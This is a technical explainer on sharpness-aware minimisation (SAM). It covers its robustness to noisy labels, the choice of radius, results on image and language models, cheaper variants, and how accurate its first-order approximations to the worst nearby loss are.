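Here z is large and positive when the model confidently predicts the example's given label. If ρ‖x‖ = 1, SAM multiplies an example's gradient by 2.5 when its label gets 95% probability (z = 3), but by only 1.03 when its label gets 5% (z = −3). Early in training, the high-probability examples are mostly labelled correctly and the low-probability ones are mostly mislabelled, so SAM keeps the correctly labelled examples influential for longer.

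That account is neat, and in real networks it turns out to be mostly wrong. Baek and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with only one factor taken at the ascent point and the other at the current weights:

| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| Only the error factor at the ascent point | 54.1% |
| Only the output gradient at the ascent point | 69.2% |
| Both (SAM) | 69.5% |

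Nearly all of the benefit comes from the output gradient. For a network with two linear layers, perturbing this factor provably approximates adding a penalty on the last layer's weights and on the activations that feed into it. Smaller weights and activations keep the network's outputs small, so the loss on correctly learned examples stays large enough to affect training and the loss on mislabelled ones can't grow very large. Adding such penalties directly to SGD gave 60.8% test accuracy, which recovers about half of SAM's gain over plain SGD, so the penalties don't fully explain the benefit.

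Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting*, looked at individual weights instead. In networks trained with half the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, SAM shrank 35–45% of the gradient's entries relative to SGD. Those entries pointed in much the same direction as the gradient from the mislabelled examples. When the researchers restored only these entries to their SGD values, the network memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under SAM. The experiment is stronger than the paper's mathematical argument, which uses a linear model where only the error factor can change and so has the same problem as the account above.

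### Choosing the radius

Foret and colleagues call ρ = 0.05 a solid default. When they reran the fine-tuning tests on eight datasets with that value, SAM still beat ordinary fine-tuning on all eight, though the gain was smaller than with a tuned ρ. On the flower photographs, for example, the error was 0.81%, compared with 0.63% when they tuned ρ.

With wrong labels the choice matters much more. The next table gives the error on correctly labelled held-out images for a two-stage version of SAM, which trains one network and then trains a second from scratch on the first one's predictions. (The original caption calls the figures accuracies, but they rise with the share of wrong labels and match SGD's error at ρ = 0.)

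| Labels changed | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 40% | 31.2% | 25.6% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 40.9% |
| 60% | 52.3% | 47.1% | 8.7% | 23.3% | 80.1% |
| 80% | 73.5% | 21.0% | 56.1% | 77.1% | 89.9% |

With 60% of the labels changed, halving the best radius ρ raises the error from 8.7% to 47.1%, and doubling it raises the error to 23.3%. At ρ = 0.5, SAM does worse than training without it at every noise level, and with 80% of the labels changed the network does no better than chance. The default ρ of 0.05 would have missed most of the benefit at three of the four noise levels. Foret and colleagues could find the right value because they had correctly labelled held-out images, which someone with a badly labelled dataset may lack.

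The best radius, ρ, also changes with the method. Baek and colleagues used 0.01 for their per-example perturbations, a tenth of the value that worked best for Foret and colleagues at most noise levels. In *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe SAM as highly sensitive to ρ and offer a variant meant to fix this. Their description fits the noisy-label results better than the fine-tuning results.

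### Image models in 2026

Recent papers still find a gain of about the same size. Most of them propose a successor to SAM and use SGD and plain SAM as baselines, so their authors have no reason to overstate SAM's gain. Two examples are *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* and *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method that holds the predicted rise in loss constant instead of ρ.

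Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, add a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with the type of network used for language. They trained it with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for transformers. The test accuracies (on ImageNet, the accuracies on its validation images) are:

| Network and dataset | Source | Without SAM | With SAM |
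|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Zhong and colleagues | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S/16), ImageNet | Zhong and colleagues | 74.3% | 79.2% |
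| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Wang and colleagues | 88.3% | 89.3% |

The first paper tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM and reused them for the other methods where it could, which favours SAM. Zhong and colleagues tuned these settings for the ordinary optimiser and then tuned only ρ for SAM, which favours the ordinary optimiser. They also trained both for the same number of epochs, so SAM used about twice the computation. For ResNet-50, the gain of 0.6 points is small enough that the ordinary optimiser might match it with extra epochs, as it did on the short schedule in 2020.

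The transformer's gain of 4.9 points is much harder to explain away. Greater overfitting without SAM doesn't fully explain it. Without SAM, the transformer's training accuracy was 18 points above its validation accuracy, compared with 16 points for ResNet-50, yet SAM helped the transformer nearly eight times as much. SAM also raised the transformer's accuracy from 32.7% to 39.2% on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

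Zhong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether SAM still helps when used with Muon, a newer optimiser that several makers of large language models have adopted. Most optimisers treat a network's weights as one long list, but Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps any direction from dominating a layer's update by setting all the update's non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions) to 1.

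Muon alone improved the transformer's accuracy by only 0.7 points over AdamW. Adding ordinary SAM to Muon raised accuracy by 5.0 points, almost the same as adding it to AdamW, so the gains from the two methods roughly add.

The researchers then applied Muon's idea to SAM, limiting the largest singular value of each layer's perturbation instead of its ordinary length. Under this limit, the steepest uphill direction is the gradient matrix with its non-zero singular values all set to 1. With Muon, this version reached the highest accuracy on both networks, 80.2% on the transformer and 78.6% on ResNet-50. With AdamW, it did slightly worse than ordinary SAM. The researchers don't know why the perturbation and the optimiser need to match. *Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) combines SAM and Muon differently, using momentum to guide the perturbation.

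### Language models

The first results for language were encouraging. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021), SAM often gave larger gains when there was less labelled training data. Results have been less encouraging for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text.

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on C4, a large collection of web text, training larger models for longer. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better. The last column gives the results for their modified version of SAM.

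| Weights | AdamW | SAM | Modified SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | failed | 2.61 |

SAM was slightly worse than AdamW at every size while using twice the computation, and its run at the largest size broke down numerically. The differences were larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was only in about the fourth decimal place. Increasing the radius ρ made SAM worse, and the best value was 0.

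Singh and colleagues attribute the failure to how SAM lowers sharpness in these models. For small ρ, SAM's gradient is approximately g + Hε̂, the ordinary gradient plus the Hessian times the one-step perturbation. The Hessian is the sum of a part from the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's outputs and a part from the curvature of those outputs with respect to the weights.

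A network can reduce the first part just by becoming more confident, whether or not its predictions are right. With two classes, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In vision transformers the two parts contributed about equally to the extra term for most of training, but in language models the first part supplied nearly all of it. SAM made the 24-million-weight language model flatter, lowering λ_max from 10.6 to 2.7, but the loss on held-out text still went up.

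Singh and colleagues' remedy is to keep the error factor from the current weights and take only the output gradient at the ascent point. The same combination preserved SAM's resistance to wrong labels in Baek and colleagues' experiments. Singh and colleagues also rescale the perturbation with the per-weight scales that AdamW already computes. Together these changes gave a lower loss than AdamW at every size, by 0.02 to 0.06. A difference of 0.02 corresponds to giving the correct next word (or fragment of a word) about 2% more probability on average. Both methods again ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW used half the computation. In pretraining, more steps usually mean more new text, and an AdamW run with twice the steps might well have closed the gap.

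Another, simpler reason is probably that SAM mainly helps when a model has begun to fit its training data much better than new data. These language models saw no batch more than once, so there was little overfitting to prevent.

### Cheaper versions

Several methods try to keep SAM's gain without the second gradient. The simplest is to use SAM for only part of training. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with SGD for 160 epochs, then switched to SAM for the last 40. Final accuracy was only slightly lower than with SAM throughout, and training took about 1.2 times the computation of SGD instead of twice. They argue that the gradient is so large early in training that curvature has little influence on SAM's update. This evidence comes from one small network, but the method takes little extra computation to try.

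ESAM (Efficient SAM) saves computation by sharing work between SAM's two passes and using only some of the data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it did at least as well as SAM. On ImageNet, for example, it reached 77.0% accuracy with ResNet-50, compared with 76.7% for SAM.

One-pass methods need only one backward pass per step because they get the perturbation from something that training has already computed. One approach reuses the optimiser's momentum. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, instead keep a running average of the weights, perturb that average in the direction of the current weights, and take the gradient there. They report better accuracy than SAM across several networks and datasets.

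It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the perturbation. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed between about 81.2% and 82.3% as the perturbation radius ρ ranged from 0.01 to 5, and repeated runs at a single setting varied by up to half a percentage point. A 500-fold change in radius would severely reduce ordinary SAM's accuracy. At ρ = 0.01 the method is nearly the same as taking gradients at the averaged weights, and it still reached 81.7%, so the averaging may account for most of the improvement.

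## When are the two approximations accurate?

SAM uses ρg/‖g‖ in place of the true worst perturbation and leaves the Jacobian term out of the gradient. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* repeats the usual justification for the perturbation formula, that it solves the maximisation when ρ is small. For both approximations, "small" means small relative to ‖g‖/λ_max, the length of the gradient divided by the largest curvature. Training usually keeps ρ constant, as Si and Yun note, while the gradient shrinks on the way to a minimum, so both approximations can be good early in training and poor near the end.

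### Slope against curvature

The formula for SAM's perturbation keeps the slope term gᵀε of the second-order expansion and ignores the curvature term ½εᵀHε. Within distance ρ, the slope term can add at most ρ‖g‖ and the curvature term at most ½ρ²λ_max, so the worst nearby loss is at most

L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²λ_max

as Kaur and colleagues show for a quadratic loss. Dividing the curvature term by the slope term gives ρλ_max/(2‖g‖). The linear approximation is therefore safe when

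‖g‖ is well above ½ρλ_max

This threshold is 0.25 when ρ = 0.05 and λ_max = 10. It rises to 5 with the same ρ and λ_max = 200, which is about the value that *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports for a ResNet-18 after SAM training.

For the bowl from the worked example, L = ½(10x² + y²) with ρ = 0.1, the threshold gradient length is 0.5. At (0.1, 1) the gradient has length 1.414, nearly three times the threshold. The loss is 0.55 there, 0.719 at SAM's ascent point, and about 0.725 at the highest point within the radius. SAM's step therefore achieves 96% of the largest possible rise in loss.

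At (0, 0.01), almost at the minimum, the gradient has length 0.01, one fiftieth of the threshold. It points along the valley floor, so SAM moves to (0, 0.11), where the loss is 0.006. Moving the same distance up the steep side of the valley gives a loss of 0.050. SAM's step produces only 12% of the possible rise in loss, so it misses most of the sharpness.

### A bound on the shortfall

We can bound how far the one-step loss falls below the true maximum. Suppose every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −β and β at all points w + ε within distance ρ of w. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at any of these points differs from the linear prediction L(w) + gᵀε by at most ½βρ². Let ε* be the perturbation within this distance that maximises the loss.

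1. The linear prediction at ε* is at most L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so L(w + ε*) ≤ L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½βρ².
2. The linear prediction at SAM's ε̂ is exactly L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so L(w + ε̂) ≥ L(w) + ρ‖g‖ − ½βρ².
3. Subtracting the second line from the first gives L(w + ε*) − L(w + ε̂) ≤ βρ².

The difference can't be negative, because ε̂ is one of the perturbations that the maximum is taken over. If L is convex, that is, it never curves downwards, the loss at the ascent point is at least L(w) + ρ‖g‖, so the bound halves to ½βρ².

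For the bowl, β = 10 and the loss is convex, so the bound is 0.05. The actual shortfall is 0.006 at (0.1, 1) and 0.044 at (0, 0.01). The bound doesn't depend on the gradient, so it is much larger than the shortfall at the first point and close to it at the second.

When the loss curves downwards in some directions, the shortfall can come close to the full βρ². For example, let L = 5(x² − y²), a saddle with β = 10, and start at the point (0, 0.001) with ρ = 0.1. The gradient is (0, −0.01), so SAM moves to (0, −0.099), where the loss is −0.049. The true maximum is about 0.050, reached by moving along x, so the shortfall is 0.099 against a bound of 0.1. SAM's ascent step lowers the loss because the slope reverses at y = 0.

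In a network with β = 200 and ρ = 0.05, the error bound βρ² is 0.5. Late in training, when the loss is near zero, this bound is too large to guarantee on its own that the approximation is accurate. The bound is proportional to ρ², so at ρ = 0.01 it is only 0.02.

For convex losses the same inequalities also limit the relative error. SAM finds a rise of at least ρ‖g‖, and the true rise is at most ρ‖g‖ + ½βρ², so the share that SAM finds is at least

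1 / (1 + βρ/(2‖g‖))

The formula guarantees half of the rise when ‖g‖ = ½βρ, and 91% of it when ‖g‖ is ten times as large.

### The exact worst point on a quadratic

If the loss really is quadratic within the radius, the worst perturbation has an almost explicit formula. Optimisation researchers call the task of maximising gᵀε + ½εᵀHε subject to ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ a trust-region problem. When the worst point lies on the edge of the ball, the gradient there, g + Hε, must point straight outwards. Otherwise, sliding along the edge would raise the loss further. So g + Hε = με for some number μ ≥ 0, or

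(μI − H)ε = g, with ‖ε‖ = ρ and μ ≥ λ_max

The condition μ ≥ λ_max separates the true maximum from other points where the gradient points outwards. Moving from ε to any other allowed perturbation ε + d changes the loss by μεᵀd + ½dᵀHd. Since ‖ε + d‖ ≤ ‖ε‖, 2εᵀd is at most −‖d‖². The change is therefore at most −½dᵀ(μI − H)d, which can't be positive when μ is at least λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of H, so the condition is sufficient for ε to be a maximum.

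Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, where the gradient has component gᵢ, the two perturbations are

exact: gᵢ/(μ − λᵢ)  SAM: ρgᵢ/‖g‖

SAM scales every component of the gradient by the same factor, while the exact solution scales components more in directions of higher curvature. If μ is much larger than every eigenvalue, μ − λᵢ is close to μ in all directions, so the exact solution is close to g/μ. Its length must be ρ, so μ ≈ ‖g‖/ρ and the exact solution is close to SAM's perturbation. The equation also implies that μ lies between ‖g‖/ρ + λ_min and ‖g‖/ρ + λ_max, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. For μ to be much larger than the eigenvalues, ‖g‖ must therefore be large compared with ρ times the curvature, which is the same accuracy condition as before.

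At (0.1, 1), solving for the μ that gives length 0.1 yields μ ≈ 21.46. The exact perturbation is then (1/11.46, 1/20.46) ≈ (0.087, 0.049), against SAM's (0.071, 0.071). The next table follows the bowl inwards along a line on which the gradient always points in the direction (1, 1), so that SAM's perturbation never changes:

| Weights | ‖g‖ | μ | Exact perturbation | Rise SAM finds | True rise | Share |
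|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | 1.414 | 21.5 | (0.087, 0.049) | 0.169 | 0.175 | 96% |
| (0.01, 0.1) | 0.141 | 11.0 | (0.099, 0.010) | 0.042 | 0.061 | 69% |
| (0.001, 0.01) | 0.014 | 10.1 | (0.100, 0.001) | 0.029 | 0.051 | 57% |

As the gradient shrinks, μ falls towards λ_max = 10 and the exact perturbation turns towards the steep direction. SAM's share levels off at 55% because half of the squared length of SAM's perturbation is still in that direction.

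At (0, 0.01) the gradient has no component in the steep direction, so the equation has no solution of length ρ with μ above 10. Textbooks call this the hard case. In this case, μ equals λ_max, so μI − H has no inverse, and the solution gains a component of either sign along the steepest eigenvector. The two worst perturbations are (0.09999, 0.0011) and (−0.09999, 0.0011), and they give the same loss.

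SAM's perturbation can be accurate even when the gradient is small. On a quadratic, it is exactly right whenever g is an eigenvector of H, with eigenvalue λ, and ‖g‖ ≥ ρ(λ_max − λ). It is therefore exact for any nonzero g along the steepest eigenvector. At (0.001, 0), for instance, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.001 and the true rise is 0.051, but SAM's perturbation still reaches the worst point exactly. The error in the predicted rise doesn't affect SAM's update, which depends on the perturbation's direction. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) proves that under certain conditions training with SAM brings the gradient close to the direction of the steepest eigenvector, so near a minimum SAM can be more accurate than the threshold suggests.

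The gradient at the ascent point, which SAM uses for its update, usually points closer to the true worst point than g does. At (0.1, 1), the direction of g is 16° away from that of the exact perturbation, while the gradient at the ascent point, (1.707, 1.071), is only 3° away. This is because the ascent-point gradient equals g plus a multiple of Hg, and multiplying by H enlarges the steep components. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* proves that, for quadratic losses with positive curvature everywhere, the loss beyond some distance from w is higher along the ascent-point gradient than along g, provided the two aren't parallel. Close to w the order reverses, since g is the steepest direction there. The paper also proves that some other mixture of the two gradients gives a higher loss still, and its plots from a ResNet-18 show that the ascent-point gradient often points only roughly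 towards the worst point.

### The dropped Jacobian term

SAM leaves the term Jᵀ∇L(w + ε̂) out of the gradient of the one-step loss. With ĝ = g/‖g‖ for the direction of the gradient, the Jacobian from the derivation of the update is J = (ρ/‖g‖)(I − ĝĝᵀ)H. Both matrices in it are symmetric, so transposing J only reverses their order, and the dropped term is

(ρ/‖g‖) H (I − ĝĝᵀ) ∇L(w + ε̂)

It looks as if it were proportional to ρ, but it is smaller. To first order, the gradient at the ascent point is g + ρHĝ. The matrix I − ĝĝᵀ removes everything parallel to g, so it removes g completely and leaves

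(ρ²/‖g‖) H (I − ĝĝᵀ) Hĝ

plus terms in ρ³ and higher. For a fixed gradient the dropped term is thus of order ρ², while the change that SAM makes to the ordinary gradient, ρHĝ, is of order ρ. If g is an eigenvector of H, then Hĝ is parallel to g as well and the leading part vanishes too. The dropped term is largest when the gradient mixes directions of very different curvature.

But the dropped Jacobian term contains the factor 1/‖g‖, so it can be large when the gradient is small. On the bowl at (0.1, 1), it is (0.225, −0.0225). The table compares three gradients at the points used before: the one SAM uses, the same gradient with the Jacobian term restored, and the gradient of the exact SAM objective.

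| Weights | SAM | With the Jacobian term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | (1.707, 1.071) | (1.932, 1.048) | (1.872, 1.049) |
| (0.01, 0.1) | (0.807, 0.171) | (3.057, −0.054) | (1.095, 0.110) |
| (0.001, 0.01) | (0.717, 0.081) | (23.2, −2.17) | (1.010, 0.011) |

At the first point, restoring the term brings the gradient closer to the exact one, reducing the error from 0.167 to 0.060. The ordinary gradient, (1, 1), has an error of 0.874. At the second point, restoring the term makes the error nearly seven times as large, and at the third it gives a gradient more than twenty times too long.

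The term is a correct derivative of the one-step loss at all three points, but near a minimum that loss approximates the true objective poorly. There the one-step loss is close to ½ρ²ĝᵀHĝ, half of ρ² times the curvature in the direction of the gradient. Because g is almost zero, a tiny move of the weights can lower this value by turning the gradient towards a flatter direction. The bowl becomes no flatter, but SAM's perturbation no longer points up its steep side. This may partly explain why Foret and colleagues got worse results in an initial experiment that kept the term.

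Leaving out the Jacobian term therefore slightly reduces accuracy where the gradient is large, but avoids a serious error where it is small. Wen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying which minima each method favours. Among minima with equal loss, they show that the exact SAM objective favours those with the smallest λ_max, while the one-step loss favours those whose smallest non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is lowest. SAM without the Jacobian term, run on the full training set, favours a small λ_max, as the exact objective does.

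### Why the exact gradient has no such term

The gradient of the exact objective needs no Jacobian term, even though the worst perturbation ε* changes with w. The Jacobian term multiplies the derivative of ε* by the loss gradient at w + ε*. If ε* lies strictly inside the ball, that gradient is zero, so the term is zero. If ε* lies on the edge, the gradient is parallel to ε*, as in the trust-region equation. As w changes, ε* may turn, but its length stays at ρ, so its derivative in any direction of w is perpendicular to ε*. The derivative is therefore also perpendicular to the gradient, and their product is zero.

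Danskin's theorem, named after the mathematician John M. Danskin, who published it in 1967, makes this rigorous without assuming that ε* moves smoothly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states it for adversarial training, where the perturbation applies to the input instead of the weights. Applied to SAM, with a continuously differentiable loss, the theorem gives the slope of the worst nearby loss in any direction h as the largest value of hᵀ∇L(w + ε*) over all the worst perturbations ε*. If there is only one, the objective is differentiable and its gradient is simply

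∇L(w + ε*)

For the bowl at (0.1, 1), the exact gradient (1.872, 1.049) is 21.46 times the exact perturbation (0.087, 0.049), so the two are parallel. SAM's perturbation has direction (1, 1), but the gradient at its ascent point has direction (1.707, 1.071). Because these directions differ, SAM has a non-zero Jacobian term.

Two conditions in the theorem can fail for SAM. One is that the worst perturbation is unique. At (0, 0.01) on the bowl there are two worst perturbations, with gradients of about (1, 0.011) and (−1, 0.011), and the objective has a crease along the valley floor. If an algorithm finds the first perturbation exactly and steps downhill by 0.01 times its gradient, it arrives at (−0.01, 0.0099), where the worst nearby loss is 0.061, up from 0.050. A shorter step in the same direction would also raise the worst loss. Moving along the floor towards the minimum would lower it.

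*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* wrongly claimed in a corollary that the gradient at any one maximiser gives a direction of descent as long as it isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. So even a perfect maximiser would not guarantee progress on the SAM objective at every point, and near the floor of a steep valley the step could increase the objective.

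The other condition is that ε* is a maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an inferior solution may give a useless update direction, and describes a case where the direction is zero and training halts. SAM has the same problem exactly at a minimum, where its perturbation and update are both zero even if a flatter minimum is nearby.

Away from such points, the error has a simple bound. If the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between −β and β, gradients at two points differ by at most β times the distance between them. SAM's gradient therefore differs from the exact one by at most β‖ε̂ − ε*‖. At (0.1, 1) the perturbations are 0.027 apart, so the bound is 0.27, and the actual error is 0.167. Since neither perturbation is longer than ρ, the error is always at most 2βρ.

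### SAM as a penalty on the gradient norm

Both approximations have a simpler reading. The linear approximation turns the SAM objective into

L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖

which is the training loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of ‖∇L‖ is Hĝ, so the gradient of the whole expression is g + ρHĝ. The gradient at SAM's ascent point is also g + ρHĝ, up to terms of order ρ². To first order in ρ, SAM is therefore gradient descent on the loss plus a gradient-norm penalty.

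On a quadratic loss, the SAM gradient exactly equals the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖, because the gradient changes at a constant rate along a straight line. The loss after SAM's ascent step is L + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²ĝᵀHĝ, and the gradient of the last term is the Jacobian term that SAM drops. Dropping it therefore has the same effect as leaving the curvature term out of the objective. This is consistent with SAM's other approximation, which also ignores curvature when choosing the perturbation.

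Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, start from the penalty and arrive at SAM. They minimise L + c‖∇L‖, where c sets the strength of the penalty. This requires the product Hĝ, which they estimate by taking the gradient a short distance r uphill, subtracting the gradient at w, and dividing by r. The update becomes a weighted average of two gradients:

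(1 − α)∇L(w) + α∇L(w + rĝ), with α = c/r

Setting α = 1 gives SAM, in which ρ is both the strength of the penalty and the distance r used to estimate the curvature. These two values needn't be equal. The estimate gets worse if r is too large, because the Hessian changes over that distance, and also if r is too small, because the two gradients become nearly identical and rounding errors dominate their difference. Tuning α separately lowered the CIFAR-100 error of a WideResNet-28-10 from 16.5% with SAM to 16.0%, though tuning an extra setting would be expected to help a little.

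The equivalence assumes that the loss has useful second derivatives, which is doubtful for ReLU networks. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at zero input, and the unit's second derivative is zero everywhere else. Software that computes Hĝ by differentiating twice therefore misses any curvature that comes from units switching on or off. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, found that strengthening an explicit gradient penalty made ReLU networks less accurate, while the penalty helped networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative. The difference between gradients at two points, as in SAM, can capture the effect of a unit that switches on or off between them.

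The penalty also makes clear what SAM does as the gradient vanishes. In one dimension, with loss ½ax², the penalised loss is

½ax² + ρa|x|

The penalty ρa|x| is V-shaped, with its point at the minimum. As x approaches the minimum, the ordinary gradient ax shrinks to zero, but the penalty still pulls x towards the minimum with constant strength ρa. In more dimensions, the penalty's gradient is ρHĝ, which outweighs the ordinary gradient once ‖g‖ falls below ρ times the curvature in the direction of g.

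A pull that doesn't fade makes the weights overshoot. Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, work this out for the loss ½ax² with learning rate η = 1/a. Gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step. SAM jumps to a distance ρ on the other side and then bounces between −ρ and ρ forever, with a gradient of length aρ. That is twice the threshold ½ρλ_max from the start of this section, so in this example SAM never gets close enough to the minimum for the linear approximation to fail badly. With a smaller learning rate it does. The bouncing then settles at a distance of

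ηaρ/(2 − ηa)

from the minimum, which is about ρ/19 when η = 0.1/a. A learning rate that decays during training, as most schedules require, therefore moves SAM into the region where the approximation is poor.

To fix this, Adly and Le shorten the perturbation once the gradient becomes small, so that the gradient changes by no more than a fixed fraction along the way. Their version converges to points with zero gradient. But the perturbation also vanishes at those points, so the method no longer accounts for sharpness there, even though the true objective still depends on it.

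The gradient is zero at any minimum, sharp or flat, so the penalty is zero too. The two valleys compared earlier have curvatures of 100 and 1 and minimum losses of 0 and 0.05. At ρ = 0.1, the exact SAM objective is clearly lower in the flat valley. But the penalised loss at the bottom is lower in the sharp valley, because it equals the ordinary training loss there.

The penalised loss favours the flat valley only away from the bottom. At a distance of 0.05 from the bottom, it is 0.625 in the sharp valley and about 0.056 in the flat one. With a learning rate of 0.01, SAM bounces at a distance of 0.1 from the bottom of the sharp valley, where the ordinary loss is 0.5, and at 0.0005 from the bottom of the flat one, where it is barely above 0.05. If SAM prefers flat minima, that preference must come from how the weights move around a minimum, because the penalised loss that SAM approximately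 descends gives flat minima no advantage at the bottom.

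## Does a more accurate maximisation give better models?

A more accurate maximisation usually doesn't give better models. Improving one of SAM's two approximations while leaving everything else alone barely changes test error, even where the improved method finds a much higher loss nearby. Some redesigned perturbations beat SAM on image tasks by up to about 1.5 points of accuracy, but not all of them maximise the loss more accurately.

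### Restoring the Jacobian term

Foret and colleagues trained a fairly small WideResNet-40x2 on CIFAR-10 with and without the Jacobian term. Throughout both runs, they measured the cosine similarity between the two versions of the update, where 1 means they point the same way. The similarity stayed very close to 1 for the first half of training and fell as the network converged. The run without the Jacobian term had the lower final test error.

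The timing is consistent with the algebra, since the dropped term grows as the gradient shrinks. The worse test error may have the same cause, because restoring the term near a minimum can move the update further from the true objective's gradient, as it did on the two-weight bowl. But the experiment covers only one network on one dataset, and Foret and colleagues call the reason for the result unclear.

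### Taking more ascent steps

A more direct improvement is to search for the worst nearby point with projected gradient ascent, which takes several steps uphill, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the point back to the edge of the ball of radius ρ whenever it leaves. With k ascent steps, each update needs k + 1 gradients, so five steps take three times the computation of ordinary SAM.

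Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet this way on both CIFAR datasets, with 20 runs per setting. Their sharpness figure is the rise in the training error rate on the current mini-batch (apparently in percentage points), not the rise in the loss:

| Ascent steps | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 sharpness found | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 sharpness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77% | 0.17 | 16.72% | 0.82 |
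| 2 | 2.76% | 0.82 | 16.59% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.73% | 1.49 | 16.62% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 2.77% | 2.26 | 16.60% | 2.82 |

With more maximisation steps, the sharpness found on CIFAR-10 rose thirteenfold, but the test error didn't change. On CIFAR-100 there was a real gain of about 0.12 points, but two steps were enough to get all of it, and it is small compared with the 2.3 points that SAM gained over SGD in the main experiment with a wide ResNet. For most of training, one step found a point with nearly as high a loss as several steps did. The difference grew near convergence, where the gradient is small and the linear approximation should be least accurate.

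Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, noticed a problem with the sharpness columns. Each row uses its own number of steps to measure sharpness as well as to train, so a larger figure could mean a better search, a sharper model, or both. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.05, splitting the radius evenly between the steps, and then measured every model in the same way, by the rise in loss at SAM's one-step ascent point:

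| Ascent steps | Test accuracy | Rise in loss at the one-step ascent point | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 0.0048 ± 0.0027 | 0.0473 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 0.0096 ± 0.0034 | 0.0465 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 0.0081 ± 0.0030 | 0.0477 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 0.0092 ± 0.0034 | 0.0464 |

They conclude that better approximations make SAM generalise worse. Their table doesn't support that, because accuracy and the generalisation gap differ between rows by no more than the noise. The one-step model looks flatter, but the ranges overlap, and the flatness measure favours it because it uses the one-step ascent point, the same point where ordinary SAM takes its gradient. A model trained with five steps could still have a lower worst-case loss. The study also covers only one network on one dataset, and they left out their CIFAR-100 runs because there were too few to report.

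*Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) measured how much sharpness one ascent step misses by comparing it with 100 steps on networks that had already finished training, so that only the search varied. At ρ = 0.1, the longer search found up to ten times as much sharpness. The gap was largest for a network trained without SAM on CIFAR-10, with one perturbation shared by 1,024 examples, and it tended to be smaller when fewer examples shared a perturbation.

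Training with ten maximisation steps instead of one took five and a half times the computation but gave no noticeable improvement in test error at the best radius ρ, either for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the main effect was to lower the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05.

### Searching less carefully

*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) reports that computing the ascent gradient from only 20% of the mini-batch worked as well as using all of it. Training steps took 20–40% longer than without SAM, instead of 100% longer. The test was small and was run to save computation, but it suggests that the accuracy of the maximisation does not matter much.

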